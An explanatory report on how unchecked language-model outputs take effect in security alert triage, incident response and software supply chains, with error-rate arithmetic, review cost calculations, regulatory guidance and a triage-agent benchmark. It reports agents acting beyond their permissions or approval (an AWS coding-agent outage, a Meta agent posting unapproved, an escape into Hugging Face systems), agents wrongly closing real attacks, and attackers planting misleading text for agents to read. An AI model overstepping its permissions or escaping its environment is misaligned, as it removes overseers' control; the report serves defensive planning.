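# Unverified AI outputs in security monitoring, incident response and software supply chains

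## What counts as an unverified AI output, and the three workflows it can enter

Security teams now use language models to judge alerts, write detection rules, summarize incidents, repair systems and choose software packages. These are AI systems that produce text, including code, rules and commands. An unverified output is any verdict, text, rule or change from such a system that nobody has checked against evidence independent of the AI. It may well be correct, but in security work it often takes effect without anyone knowing whether it is. For example, an alert may be removed from the queue, or a package may be included in a product.

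One common alert is the "impossible traveler" alert. An employee's account signs in from Lyon at 9:02 and from Singapore at 9:40, and the sign-in service logs both events. A detection rule, a stored pattern that raises an alert when logged activity matches it, compares the distance with the elapsed time and triggers the alert. The alert goes to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. An analyst looks up the Singapore IP address. If it belongs to the company's own VPN, which routes staff traffic through other locations, the VPN explains the apparent travel and the analyst closes the alert with a one-line note. If it belongs to an unfamiliar hosting provider, someone may have stolen the employee's session, so the analyst escalates the alert.

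A language model can now triage alerts in an analyst's place. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations. One of them, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, said a language model there already triages impossible-traveler alerts.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025) built an experimental system of this general kind in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. One call to the model receives the alert with an overview of the logs and picks queries to run. Another call summarizes the results. A final call receives only that summary and returns a verdict of malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. The last of these verdicts repeats the process, while a benign verdict ends the investigation. If a SOC connects the benign verdict to its ticket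 system, the alert closes with a note much like the one the analyst would have left. A closed alert may get no further review (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*), so if the session really was stolen, the attacker can continue using it.

### The three workflows

The traveler alert passed through the monitoring workflow. Computers, network devices and cloud services write logs, and rules turn a tiny part of them into alerts. Analysts then triage the alerts, closing each one or escalating it for investigation. People used to decide which rules to run and what to do with each alert, but AI may now make either decision. A mistake in a rule usually does more harm than a mistake in triage, because a wrong verdict loses one alert while a wrong exclusion in a rule suppresses every later alert of that kind.

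Incident response starts once somebody believes an attack is real, and proceeds through investigation, containment (cutting the attacker off), repair and a report. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a study by Yang, Chen and colleagues of the SOC at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, reconstructs one case. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a server there through a misconfigured database, and two minutes later downloaded three files to it. Analysts confirmed the malicious download, blocked traffic to and from the server, suspended related servers and later restored an image of the machine for forensic work. Investigations after successful attacks at that center took 53 days on average, which leaves a lot of work that could be handed to an AI system. It can draft the timeline, recommend or carry out the block, write the repair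 script and produce the report. AI report writing was still on trial when Thurner and colleagues interviewed one engineer, who later told them it had gone into production.

The software supply chain workflow begins earlier, when a developer needs a library, for example one that handles calendar files. The developer picks a package from a registry, a public store such as npm or PyPI, and adds its name and version to the project's list of dependencies (outside packages the project uses). Colleagues review the change. The build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish software, then downloads the package and its own dependencies, and publishes a release for other people to install. People used to choose the package, review the change and decide whether to publish. Now a coding agent, a language model that calls tools in a loop and can therefore act as well as write, may choose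 the package. Occasionally it chooses a package name that the model invented, which an attacker could register. Other automation may accept the change and publish the result. Errors here spread further than in a SOC because they reach everyone who installs the release.

### When an unverified output becomes a bypass

A bypass occurs when an unverified output takes effect at a point where the organization required human judgment or assumed it would happen. Suppose a bank decides in writing that AI will close alerts about expired certificates without an analyst looking at them. Those closures are unverified but are not bypasses. They would be bypasses if the bank had also promised its regulator that an analyst looks at every alert.

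Sometimes no check exists. For example, a hospital's SOC might set alerts to close automatically on the AI's verdict alone. Managers might believe that analysts review the closed alerts afterward, when the analysts have no screen that shows those alerts.

Some AI outputs get only nominal review, a step that a person completes without checking the output well enough to catch an error. For example, an analyst at the end of a night shift might approve sixty AI verdicts in ten minutes. That leaves ten seconds per verdict, which is not enough to open a log. A SOC manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues predicted that because the tool works, people will skip the review once, then "again and again", until nobody notices that the model is making the decisions. The manager had not measured this, but a few practitioners in the same study admitted that they do not always verify what a model gives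 them. This is partly explained by automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment.

Even a competent check can come too late. For example, an agent might conclude at 2 a.m. that a payroll server is sending stolen data abroad and disconnect it. At 8 a.m. an engineer examines the logs, finds that the transfer was a scheduled backup and reconnects the server, but the payroll run has already failed. The same SOC manager described a model that kept flagging nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft. A check can also come too late in software installation. Some package managers run a package's own code during installation, so if an agent installs a package first and asks for review afterward, the code has already run.

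The last kind of bypass depends on who seems to have written the text. An incident lead reads a colleague's note in a ticket: "Checked outbound traffic, nothing unusual." The colleague pasted that line from an AI summary and never opened the traffic logs. The lead would have questioned the line if it had come from a model, but has no reason to question a colleague who appears to have checked the traffic.

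### Verification is not approval

Verification means checking an output against evidence that does not come from the AI, while approval only requires someone with authority to accept it. The night-shift analyst approved sixty verdicts without verifying any of them. An ordinary script can also verify one claim without anyone's approval, by comparing the Singapore address with the company's own list of VPN addresses and reopening the alert if the address is missing.

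Reviews tend to go wrong because they aren't independent of the output they check. A reviewer who judges the AI's summary by whether it is convincing is checking the output against itself. In the design by Eilertsen and colleagues, the final call has no access to what the summary left out, and neither does a person or another model that reads only the summary. A reviewer could get new evidence by opening the underlying log, phoning the employee or querying the travel-booking system.

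A correct answer does not show that anyone verified it, either. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts six cases from their own SOC, with about five minutes for each and no AI allowed. The analysts reached the right verdict in 83% of 72 decisions, but reached it with a correct explanation in only 31%. In a case about developer traffic, 11 of the 12 classified the alarm correctly, but only one could say why it was false. Time pressure probably made the explanations worse than the analysts' understanding, and the study covered one small SOC. Still, a manager who counts how often reviewers are right learns little about whether they checked.

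### Counting the errors

Triage can make two kinds of error, and their names depend on what counts as "positive". Here, a positive is an alert that triage escalates. The table shows an invented queue of 1,000 alerts, 10 of which are attacks.

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 6 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 (false positives) | 891 (true negatives) | 990 |
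| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The numbers are made up, but the proportions draw on *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026). In its simulated environment, a language model removed 90% of the false positives it saw but also dismissed 31–44% of the real attacks.

Five rates follow from the table:

- The base rate, the share of all alerts that are attacks, is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
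- Precision, the share of escalated alerts that are attacks, is 6 in 105, or 5.7%.
- Recall, the share of attacks that triage escalates, is 6 in 10, or 60%.
- The false-negative rate, the share of attacks that triage judges harmless, is 4 in 10, or 40%.
- The false-omission rate, the share of closed alerts that were attacks, is 4 in 895, or 0.45%.

The false-negative rate and the false-omission rate both count the same four missed attacks. A dashboard can correctly show that more than 99.5% of closed alerts were harmless while the system misses four attacks in ten. It makes sense to compare the false-omission rate with the base rate, because closing every alert without looking would give a false-omission rate of only 1%. This triage step cut the share of attacks among closed alerts from 1% to 0.45%, a much less impressive result than the 99.5% figure suggests. One practical advantage of the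 false-omission rate is that a team can estimate it by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts, though at 0.45% it would have to recheck about 220 to expect to find one attack.

Real base rates are far lower than 1%. At the supercomputing center, Yang and colleagues linked only 0.01% of alerts to true attacks. At that rate, the invented triage step would escalate 60 attack alerts and about 100,000 harmless ones from a million alerts, for a precision of 0.06%. Axelsson (1999) concluded more generally in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detection system. False alarms also explain why buyers push triage tools to close more alerts, which risks closing more attacks.

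Test sets rarely have the same share of attack-related alerts as a live queue. Tsegai and colleagues measured false-negative rates of 40.4–70.2% across five common ways of organizing an AI investigation, using 1,247 alerts, of which 225 (18%) were attack-related. Precision and false-omission rates from such a test do not apply to a live queue. The false-negative rate applies somewhat better because it is calculated only from attacks, but only if the attacks in the queue are similar to those in the test.

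Whether they are similar depends partly on what the researchers call an attack. Yang and colleagues separate true attacks, in which someone got in or did damage, from failed attempts (at least 27% of alerts) and benign triggers (49%). A benign trigger is an alert that fires correctly on activity with a legitimate explanation, like the sign-in through the company VPN. Some practitioners refuse to call these false positives, but they count as such in the table because triage should close them. Counting failed attempts as attacks would raise that center's base rate from 0.01% to more than a quarter. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scanning and directory enumeration, so it is weak evidence of how the same systems handle a stolen session.

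The table does not include attacks that never raise an alert. Network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues examined, so neither human nor AI triage would have caught them.

### Why organizations automate anyway

The plainest reason is volume. The supercomputing center's network monitoring produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a nine-person SOC. On the quietest of those days, each alert would get about eleven seconds if all nine people did nothing else for eight hours. Since 2020, the center has let a router block some of the offending addresses without human involvement, so automated decisions in this field predate its use of language models.

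Overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity or rely on the tool's own severity score, according to the survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. The survey also defines an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. Without an AI verdict, many alerts would realistically get no verdict. *Cry Wolf* (2020), a paper on testing analysts' performance, cites research showing that human operators perform worse when true events are rare and false alarms are frequent.

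Attackers are also fast. CrowdStrike (2026), a security vendor, found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first foothold to other systems, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between one group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Both companies sell defenses against this, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also sees attacks speeding up, and Martin (2026) reports its finding that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Speed is a good argument for automatic containment but a weak one for closing alerts automatically. Closing an alert sooner doesn't stop an attacker, though it may free an analyst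 for the next one.

People also miss attacks when no AI is involved. Two of the six cases in the study by Moosmann and colleagues were real attacks, and on these the analysts got 19 of 24 answers right, with four wrong and one left blank. That miss rate of about 21% isn't comparable with the 40% and more from the AI tests, because the alerts were different and two cases are very few, but it does show that human triage isn't error-free. Kutscher reports that organizations were the first to notice their own intrusions only 52% of the time in 2025, and that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, although those organizations will already have used plenty of automation.

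Practitioners disagree about how far to automate responses. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that delay is the greater danger and that a wrongly locked account is "not a big deal", since an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another considered automated response too risky. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot copy attackers' use of agents because defenders risk breaking their own systems. The agency recommends starting with the lowest-risk actions, which are often those where the AI advises a person and does not act on any system itself. How much this lowers the risk depends on whether the person checks the advice before accepting it.

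## Tracing where AI outputs take effect and deciding which need a person

An organization has to know where its AI outputs go before it can decide which ones a person should check. A SOC that has bought only one AI triage product may still have a dozen places where text from a language model changes something, because vendors keep adding AI features to ticket systems, mail filters and code hosts already in use.

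An inventory that starts from a list of AI products will miss those features. One that starts from the things that could change works better, such as the alert queue, the detection rules, the firewall, user accounts, messages to customers and the list of dependencies. For each of these, the team lists every account and integration that can write to it, then checks whether any of what they write comes from a language model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from six agencies in five countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running. The comparison can also reveal an agent that somebody set up for a trial and forgot.

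The team then follows each output to the first change it makes outside the AI system, and records:

- who or what consumes the output
- what it can change
- whose permissions it uses
- what would stop it if it were wrong
- how long a mistake would last

The fourth entry should name only a check that actually happens. It is the easiest entry to get wrong, because people tend to write down the check that the procedure describes. One way to test whether a check happens is to send a harmless wrong output through the workflow, such as a "benign" verdict on a test alert that plainly isn't benign, and see whether anything stops it. The last entry covers both the time until somebody notices an error and the time to repair the damage.

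The table shows the entries for five invented outputs at one company.

| AI output | Consumer | What it can change | Permissions used | What would stop a mistake | How long a mistake lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Benign" verdict on an alert | Ticket system, which closes the alert | One alert leaves the queue | Triage tool's own account | Nothing, because nobody reads closed alerts | Until the attacker triggers another alert |
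| New exclusion in a detection rule | Rule engine | Every later alert that fits the exclusion | A detection engineer's login | Only a syntax check, which cannot tell whether the exclusion is too wide | No limit, because nobody has a date for rereading the rule |
| Incident summary | Incident lead, then executives and customers | Where investigators look and what the company announces | Login of the responder who pastes it | The responder, if they open the logs | Hours inside the company, but customers may keep the wrong version for good |
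| Command to isolate a laptop | Security software on the laptop | One employee's network access | Response agent's account, which can isolate any laptop | A limit of five isolations an hour, which stops only the sixth | About an hour, until the employee calls the help desk |
| Package update | Build pipeline | The code in the next release | A bot account that can accept changes | The project's tests | Until every customer installs a corrected release |

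A mistaken laptop command is short-lived because the employee complains, even though the command looks like the most drastic output in the table. A wrong verdict or exclusion leaves fewer alerts in the queue, and nobody reports the error because they never see the missing alerts.

### Routes past judgment

A team can be honestly mistaken when it lists a review step under "What would stop a mistake", because AI outputs bypass review steps in a few recurring ways.

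Some systems treat an unanswered request as approval. A response platform might propose disabling an account, give the on-call analyst ten minutes to object, and go ahead if nobody answers. The log then shows a completed approval step even if the analyst was asleep. Actions can also go ahead on an old approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn about systems that check permissions only at startup, because an outdated approval then covers whatever the agent does later. They recommend that agents stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain. Stopping in the middle of an attack is also risky, though, so it makes sense to choose the timeout behavior separately for each action. It also makes sense to log unanswered requests as unanswered.

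Another common method is to set a confidence threshold. The tool acts alone when its score is above, say, 90%, and people review the rest. Aaron Bugal of the security vendor Sophos told PCQuest that autonomous functions close more than half of the cases in its managed detection service. When an earlier stage isn't confident enough, further automated analysis follows, and a case that stays uncertain may go to a senior analyst. This is a sensible use of analysts' time, but they see only low-scoring cases, so a mistake with a high score never reaches them. The score is also an AI output, and it means little until somebody has checked a sample of high-scoring cases and counted how many were right. The agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. People set the threshold, but the model's scores still determine which cases fall below it.

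An agent may also inherit its operator's permissions. Many approval steps exist only because most employees cannot make certain changes alone, so an agent that runs under an administrator's login never encounters them. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an update agent has write access to every file on company devices. Somebody outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clear the firewall logs, and it does both. Amazon blamed overly broad permissions for an AWS outage involving its coding agent Kiro. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the software company Dariel, told IT-Online that an agent will probably follow an instruction not to disable privileged accounts, but that if the limit really matters, the agent shouldn't have that permission without a built-in approval step.

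AI drafts sometimes go out as final text. For example, a model writes an incident update in a shared document, and a colleague sends it to customers, assuming the responder has read it. An agent can also publish a draft itself. At Meta, an agent posted its answer on an internal forum before the engineer using the agent had approved it.

One AI's output can become another's trusted input. Suppose a triage model labels a server as a test machine and the asset database stores the label. A month later, a response agent wipes the server because the database lists it as disposable. The triage model's label led to the wipe, though nobody would have let that model decide which servers to wipe. The agencies describe a similar failure, in which later agents accept an earlier agent's invented result as true. They suggest, among other remedies, having redundant agents check each other's outputs, and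 they would accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions. These checks could help if each agent reads the original logs, but agents that run on the same model are still likely to make the same mistakes.

Some changes escape review because the organization stores them as data. Software teams usually require a colleague to review code changes, but a list of trusted IP addresses often sits in a database that people edit through a form. If an agent adds a hosting provider's whole address range to that list, the impossible-traveler rule stops working for sign-ins from that provider, even though the rule hasn't changed. Whether a change needs review should therefore depend on what it does, not where it is stored.

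One approval can cover far more than the person reviewed. An administrator might approve a plan to "remove stale accounts" that includes 340 accounts, one of which runs the nightly backup. A developer who is tired of prompts might tell a coding agent to stop asking before it runs a certain type of command. In both cases, the person approved a description without seeing the actions it covered.

### Choosing between approval, supervision and sampling

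A person can approve an action before it happens, supervise it with the power to interrupt, or check a sample of completed actions. Practitioners often call approval "human in the loop" and supervision "human on the loop".

Of approval, supervision and sampling, only approval can stop a mistake before it has any effect, but it makes every action wait. Supervision works only when the action is slow enough for the supervisor to intervene. If an agent rebuilds 200 servers at a rate of one every five minutes, an engineer who notices a problem after 15 minutes has lost three of them. If it deletes a database in two seconds, the engineer can't stop it in time. Sampling misses mistakes outside the sample, and most of those it finds have already taken effect. But it provides an estimate of how often the AI is wrong, and it is often the only practical choice when there are thousands of outputs.

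Whether an action needs a person's approval depends mainly on how easily someone can reverse it, how far it reaches and how urgent it is. Slankamenac recommends automating according to consequence. An agent can gather evidence or isolate one machine with little or no approval, but it should have less authority over actions that are harder to undo, spread further or change who has access to what. Some actions should be off-limits entirely.

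Judging reversibility takes care, because an engineer can undo a command without undoing its consequences. In the earlier example, reconnecting the payroll server did not fix the failed payroll run. Similarly, an analyst can reopen a closed alert at any time, but the attacker keeps whatever they took while it was closed.

The five outputs in the table can be sorted roughly as follows. Isolating a laptop is urgent, affects one employee and is easy to reverse, so it can run under supervision with a limit on how many machines the agent may isolate. A rule exclusion is easy to delete, but it affects every later alert of its kind and can nearly always wait until morning, so it should require approval. Most package updates should also require approval, because the company cannot recall the copies that customers have installed. An incident summary can circulate among responders as a labeled draft,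 but somebody should check it before it leaves the team. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) likewise has responders check AI-drafted incident updates for accuracy before distribution. Benign verdicts are usually too numerous for approval, so they should be sampled, perhaps with approval for alerts about the most important systems.

The difficult actions are both urgent and far-reaching. If somebody appears to be stealing money through a payment service, stopping the service could cost a lot of money, and so could waiting for a manager to respond. A smaller action is often best. Bugal's examples are keeping a suspicious process from moving to other systems, or keeping a user from opening new sessions, while analysts investigate. An agent at the payment company could hold transfers above a certain amount for fifteen minutes while the on-call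 manager decides what else to do. This would still inconvenience some customers, but far fewer than stopping the service would.

An organization can change modes over time. Bugal considers the first 90 to 180 days especially important for reviewing completed investigations and checking the system's decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expanding an agent's autonomy in stages and withdrawing it after failures. Starting with approval also lets the organization use reviewers' corrections to track how often the AI is wrong, provided that the reviewers really check its outputs.

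### Working out whether review pays

A rough calculation helps with the many actions that are harder to sort. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches, L the loss when a wrong output takes effect, R the cost of one review, and D the cost of delaying the action for review.

Without review, the expected loss per action is p × L. With review, the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − c) × L, but the organization pays R + D every time, whether or not the output was wrong. The saving is the difference between the two losses, so review pays when:

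p × c × L > R + D

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers catch half of its errors, and each review costs $15, including the delay. The 2% is a realistic assumption for planning, since Slankamenac suggests that a company's leaders might tolerate one or two percent of automatic actions being mistakes that someone reverses by hand.

Wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work and help-desk time. The expected gain from reviewing an isolation is 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5, less than the $15 cost of the review, so the agent should go ahead without approval.

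Wrongly stopping a payment service costs $200,000. The expected gain from human review is 0.02 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $2,000, so stopping the service should require a person's approval. With these values of p and c, review is worthwhile when a wrong action would cost more than $1,500.

Using the same $15 for both actions is a simplification. If the payment service really is under attack, a ten-minute wait could easily cost thousands of dollars. Once R + D exceeds $2,000, the rule favors acting immediately over waiting for approval, although a temporary hold on large transfers would probably be better than either. An organization can also reduce the need for approval by lowering L, for example with a help desk that can release an isolated laptop in two minutes.

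The value of c matters just as much. If reviewers catch nothing, c is zero and review adds cost without any benefit, however large the possible loss. Setting c to 0.5 is therefore a substantial assumption about the reviewers, and an organization should test it against measured catch rates.

For alerts that the AI marks for closure, p is the false-omission rate, meaning the share of those alerts that are real attacks. It is easy to confuse with the share of attacks that the AI misses. In the invented queue of 1,000 alerts described earlier, the false-omission rate was 0.45%. If a missed attack costs $100,000 and reviewers catch half of them, checking a closure is worth about $220. At the supercomputing center's base rate of 0.01%, the same triage step would have a false-omission rate of about 0.004%, and a check would be worth only about $2. At $15 per check, reviewing every closure is worthwhile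 only in the first queue, even though the triage step misses 40% of attacks in both cases.

### Where the calculation fails

An organization that has just switched on an agent doesn't know the agent's error rate, p. In the laptop example, review is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds 6%. After fifty isolations without an error, the true rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. For the payment service, review is worthwhile whenever the error rate exceeds 0.015%, so it is clear even without a precise estimate that a person should approve the stop. Unknown error rates matter most for actions with moderate losses, which are good candidates for a trial period in which people approve every action.

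The calculation also treats errors as independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a routine software update makes 400 laptops look infected within the same hour. Pricing this as 400 separate mistakes gives $200,000, but a company whose whole staff is locked out may lose much more, because nobody can cover for anyone else. The limit of five isolations an hour is meant for this situation. It is a gate, a point where the workflow holds an output until it meets a stated condition, in this case a person's approval of the sixth isolation.

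A reviewer's errors can also be correlated with the AI's. If a missing log misled the model, it may mislead the analyst too. Reviewers may also catch only the less costly errors. Suppose half of all wrong outputs cost $100, half cost $10,000, and the reviewer catches only the $100 ones. Then c is 0.5 and the average loss is $5,050, so the formula overstates the savings from review by a factor of about fifty.

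Attackers cause a worse problem because they choose the inputs. An error rate of 2% describes ordinary activity, but an attacker who can get text in front of an agent will look for a case it gets wrong, where p may be close to 1. Slankamenac points out that agents read emails, logs, tickets and web content, any of which an outsider may have written to mislead them. A good record on everyday cases is therefore a poor reason to stop requiring approval for an action that an attacker would like to trigger. One such action is deleting logs, and *Careful adoption* recommends holding requests to do so until a person has approved them. Stopping the payment service should also require approval, since an attacker who wants an outage could try to get the company's own agent to cause it.

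### What official bodies require and advise

The EU AI Act's binding rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers only high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person doesn't have to approve every action. The article sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

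Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name, but this does not ensure that they open a log. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticize the uneven division of responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers, the organizations that use the systems. In security work, the deployer sets the shift lengths and alert quotas, which probably do more than the provider's design to determine whether anyone has time to check.

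These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, they start on December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), citing delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements.

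Even after those dates, most SOC tools will probably fall outside Article 14. AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk when it serves as a safety component, and under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. The 2026 regulation further narrows "safety component" to systems intended by the provider to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. An AI tool that triages alerts at a power company would therefore not qualify, but an agent that can also shut down a turbine to protect the people around it might. Recital 55 guides interpretation of the law but is not binding, and it deals only with safety components. A tool that scores employees' behavior to find insider threats could be high-risk on separate grounds, since Annex III also lists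 systems for monitoring workers.

In the United States, the most specific official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) released with its partners on May 1. The agencies advise organizations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this limit would rule out many of the response agents that vendors now sell, including any that can disconnect a hospital's computers.

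The Australian Signals Directorate's separate guidance for defenders is more permissive. It calls for approval of "high impact or state-changing actions" but allows autonomous actions that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Isolating a laptop changes its state, so the two pieces of advice are in tension, but a company that has preapproved single-laptop isolation in writing would seem to meet the intent of both. The guidance also lists oversight fatigue as a risk and calls for organizations to verify AI outputs against evidence and context before acting on them, which is a stricter requirement than approval.

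In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated much of this advice after a test in which OpenAI's models broke out of their intended environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI deliberately ran the test without its usual deployment safeguards, so the test doesn't show how a deployed agent normally behaves. It does support Slankamenac's argument for setting limits through permissions, which an agent can't simply disregard, although these models also exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get past technical limits. The agency also wants organizations to be able to halt an agent and reverse its actions.

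The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has offered less guidance so far. In the preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) call for human review to supplement AI defense actions when a team analyzes suspicious events, and for people to check AI estimates of an incident's scope against ground truth, which means going back to the affected machines and their logs. Each recommendation is one sentence long, with no indication of how much review is enough. NIST is still reviewing comments on the draft, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page. The profile's new name follows an executive order of September 29, 2026, that has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

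NIST also plans sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page offers only an annotated outline for predictive AI, which scores or classifies. A concept paper on agent identity and authorization covers whose permissions an agent uses. The law firm Pillsbury describes that paper alongside NIST's other work on agent standards.

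## Letting AI close security alerts

A triage agent reads the alert and writes a query, which a program runs on the stored logs. For the impossible-traveler alert, the first query might retrieve what the account did after the Singapore sign-in. The agent gets the results as text and may write another query based on them. Once it has enough evidence or reaches a limit on queries, it returns a verdict, and other software closes or escalates the alert.

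Each stage limits what the agent can find. In the experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues, the model chose from four prepared queries and could add a keyword search and one query of its own. The logs covered the period from 25 minutes before the alert to five minutes after it, so an attacker who signed in and then waited ten minutes would have left little to find. The model could trigger only one more round of searching.

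Closing an alert is riskier than escalating it, because an analyst will notice a wrongly escalated alert but may never reopen a closed one. The team so learns of nearly every false alarm but very few missed attacks, and its complaints will tend to push the AI agent toward closing more alerts.

### How often agents closed real attacks

The most detailed test of this so far is ALERT-BENCH, the 1,247-alert test mentioned earlier, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026. They replayed four days of recorded logs, including a multi-stage attack, through a working security monitoring system. An agent received one alert at a time with no evidence attached and had to search the logs before closing or escalating it.

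Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had the same search tools. The table gives the results for each method, with some counts calculated from the paper's published rates.

| Method | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
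| Self-Consistency | Runs three investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticizes its own verdict and revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, missed the fewest attacks and cost the least to run. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed 67 more attacks. Direct-Prompt still closed 91 attacks among about 1,112 closed alerts, a false-omission rate of 8%, compared with 18% if every alert had been closed.

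The methods often missed different attacks. Only 26 of the 225 attacks were missed by all five, so a team that closed an alert only when all five agreed it was harmless would have missed 12% of attacks. It would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts and run five investigations per alert. A majority vote can miss more attacks, because two agents that find nothing can outvote one that has found the attack.

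### Why they closed them

In the transcripts, agents treated an empty search as a sign of safety. Suppose an agent looks for mailbox activity after the Singapore sign-in and finds none because the mail logs arrive an hour late. The search can't show whether the attacker used the mailbox, but the agent writes "no suspicious activity found" and closes the alert. In ALERT-BENCH, ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did.

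This habit looks safe in everyday use because most alerts are harmless. Across the five methods, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records at all. Of these, 937 were closed correctly and the other 211 (18%) were attacks. Attacks made up the same share of the whole sample, so closing an alert because a search found nothing was no better than closing alerts at random.

Asking the agent to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. With Self-Refine, the agent changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned correct closures into false alarms, which waste analysts' time. Chain-of-Verification reversed correct escalations, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had retrieved nothing new and had only reread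 the same material.

The agents also required no stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. They ran about the same number of searches before either verdict, and four of the five methods had found fewer records when they closed an alert. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned something before closing and 1.24 before escalating. Closing an alert calls for the more thorough search, because that may be the last time anyone examines it. The pattern is still understandable, since finding something suspicious gives an agent a reason to keep looking.

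### AIDA, a design that demands more before closing

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the investigation among three model roles and an ordinary program:

- The Strategist chooses the searches and commits to a proposed verdict, citing the records that support it.
- The Executor, which is the ordinary program, runs each search and records whether it returned something, found nothing or failed.
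- The Adversary sees the proposed verdict and the records, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps.
- The Judge decides, or orders another round of searching, up to a limit of three rounds.

The Judge may close an alert only if the records contain positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search was complete enough to justify closing it. In one case, the Strategist proposed escalating an alert about seven successful mail logins by one account within three minutes. The Adversary objected that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

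On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the attacks (3.1%), while Direct-Prompt missed 91. AIDA escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), of which only 12 were harmless, and closed the other 1,017. The 7 missed attacks made up 0.7% of the closed alerts, which is the false-omission rate. Each investigation took 13 seconds and cost about $0.11. Investigating every alert at the supercomputing center would cost roughly $2,600 to $14,600 a day, so a SOC of that size would want to filter its alerts before sending them to the agent.

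Judging by the paper's figures, the reduction in missed attacks came entirely from the Strategist's stage rather than from the debate between agents. The Judge overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all of them false alarms, and never reversed a proposal by the Strategist to close a real attack. In a smaller test with 54 attacks, the Strategist alone missed four, as did the full system. The Strategist alone raised five false alarms and the full system raised one, but the Strategist used less than a fifth as much text.

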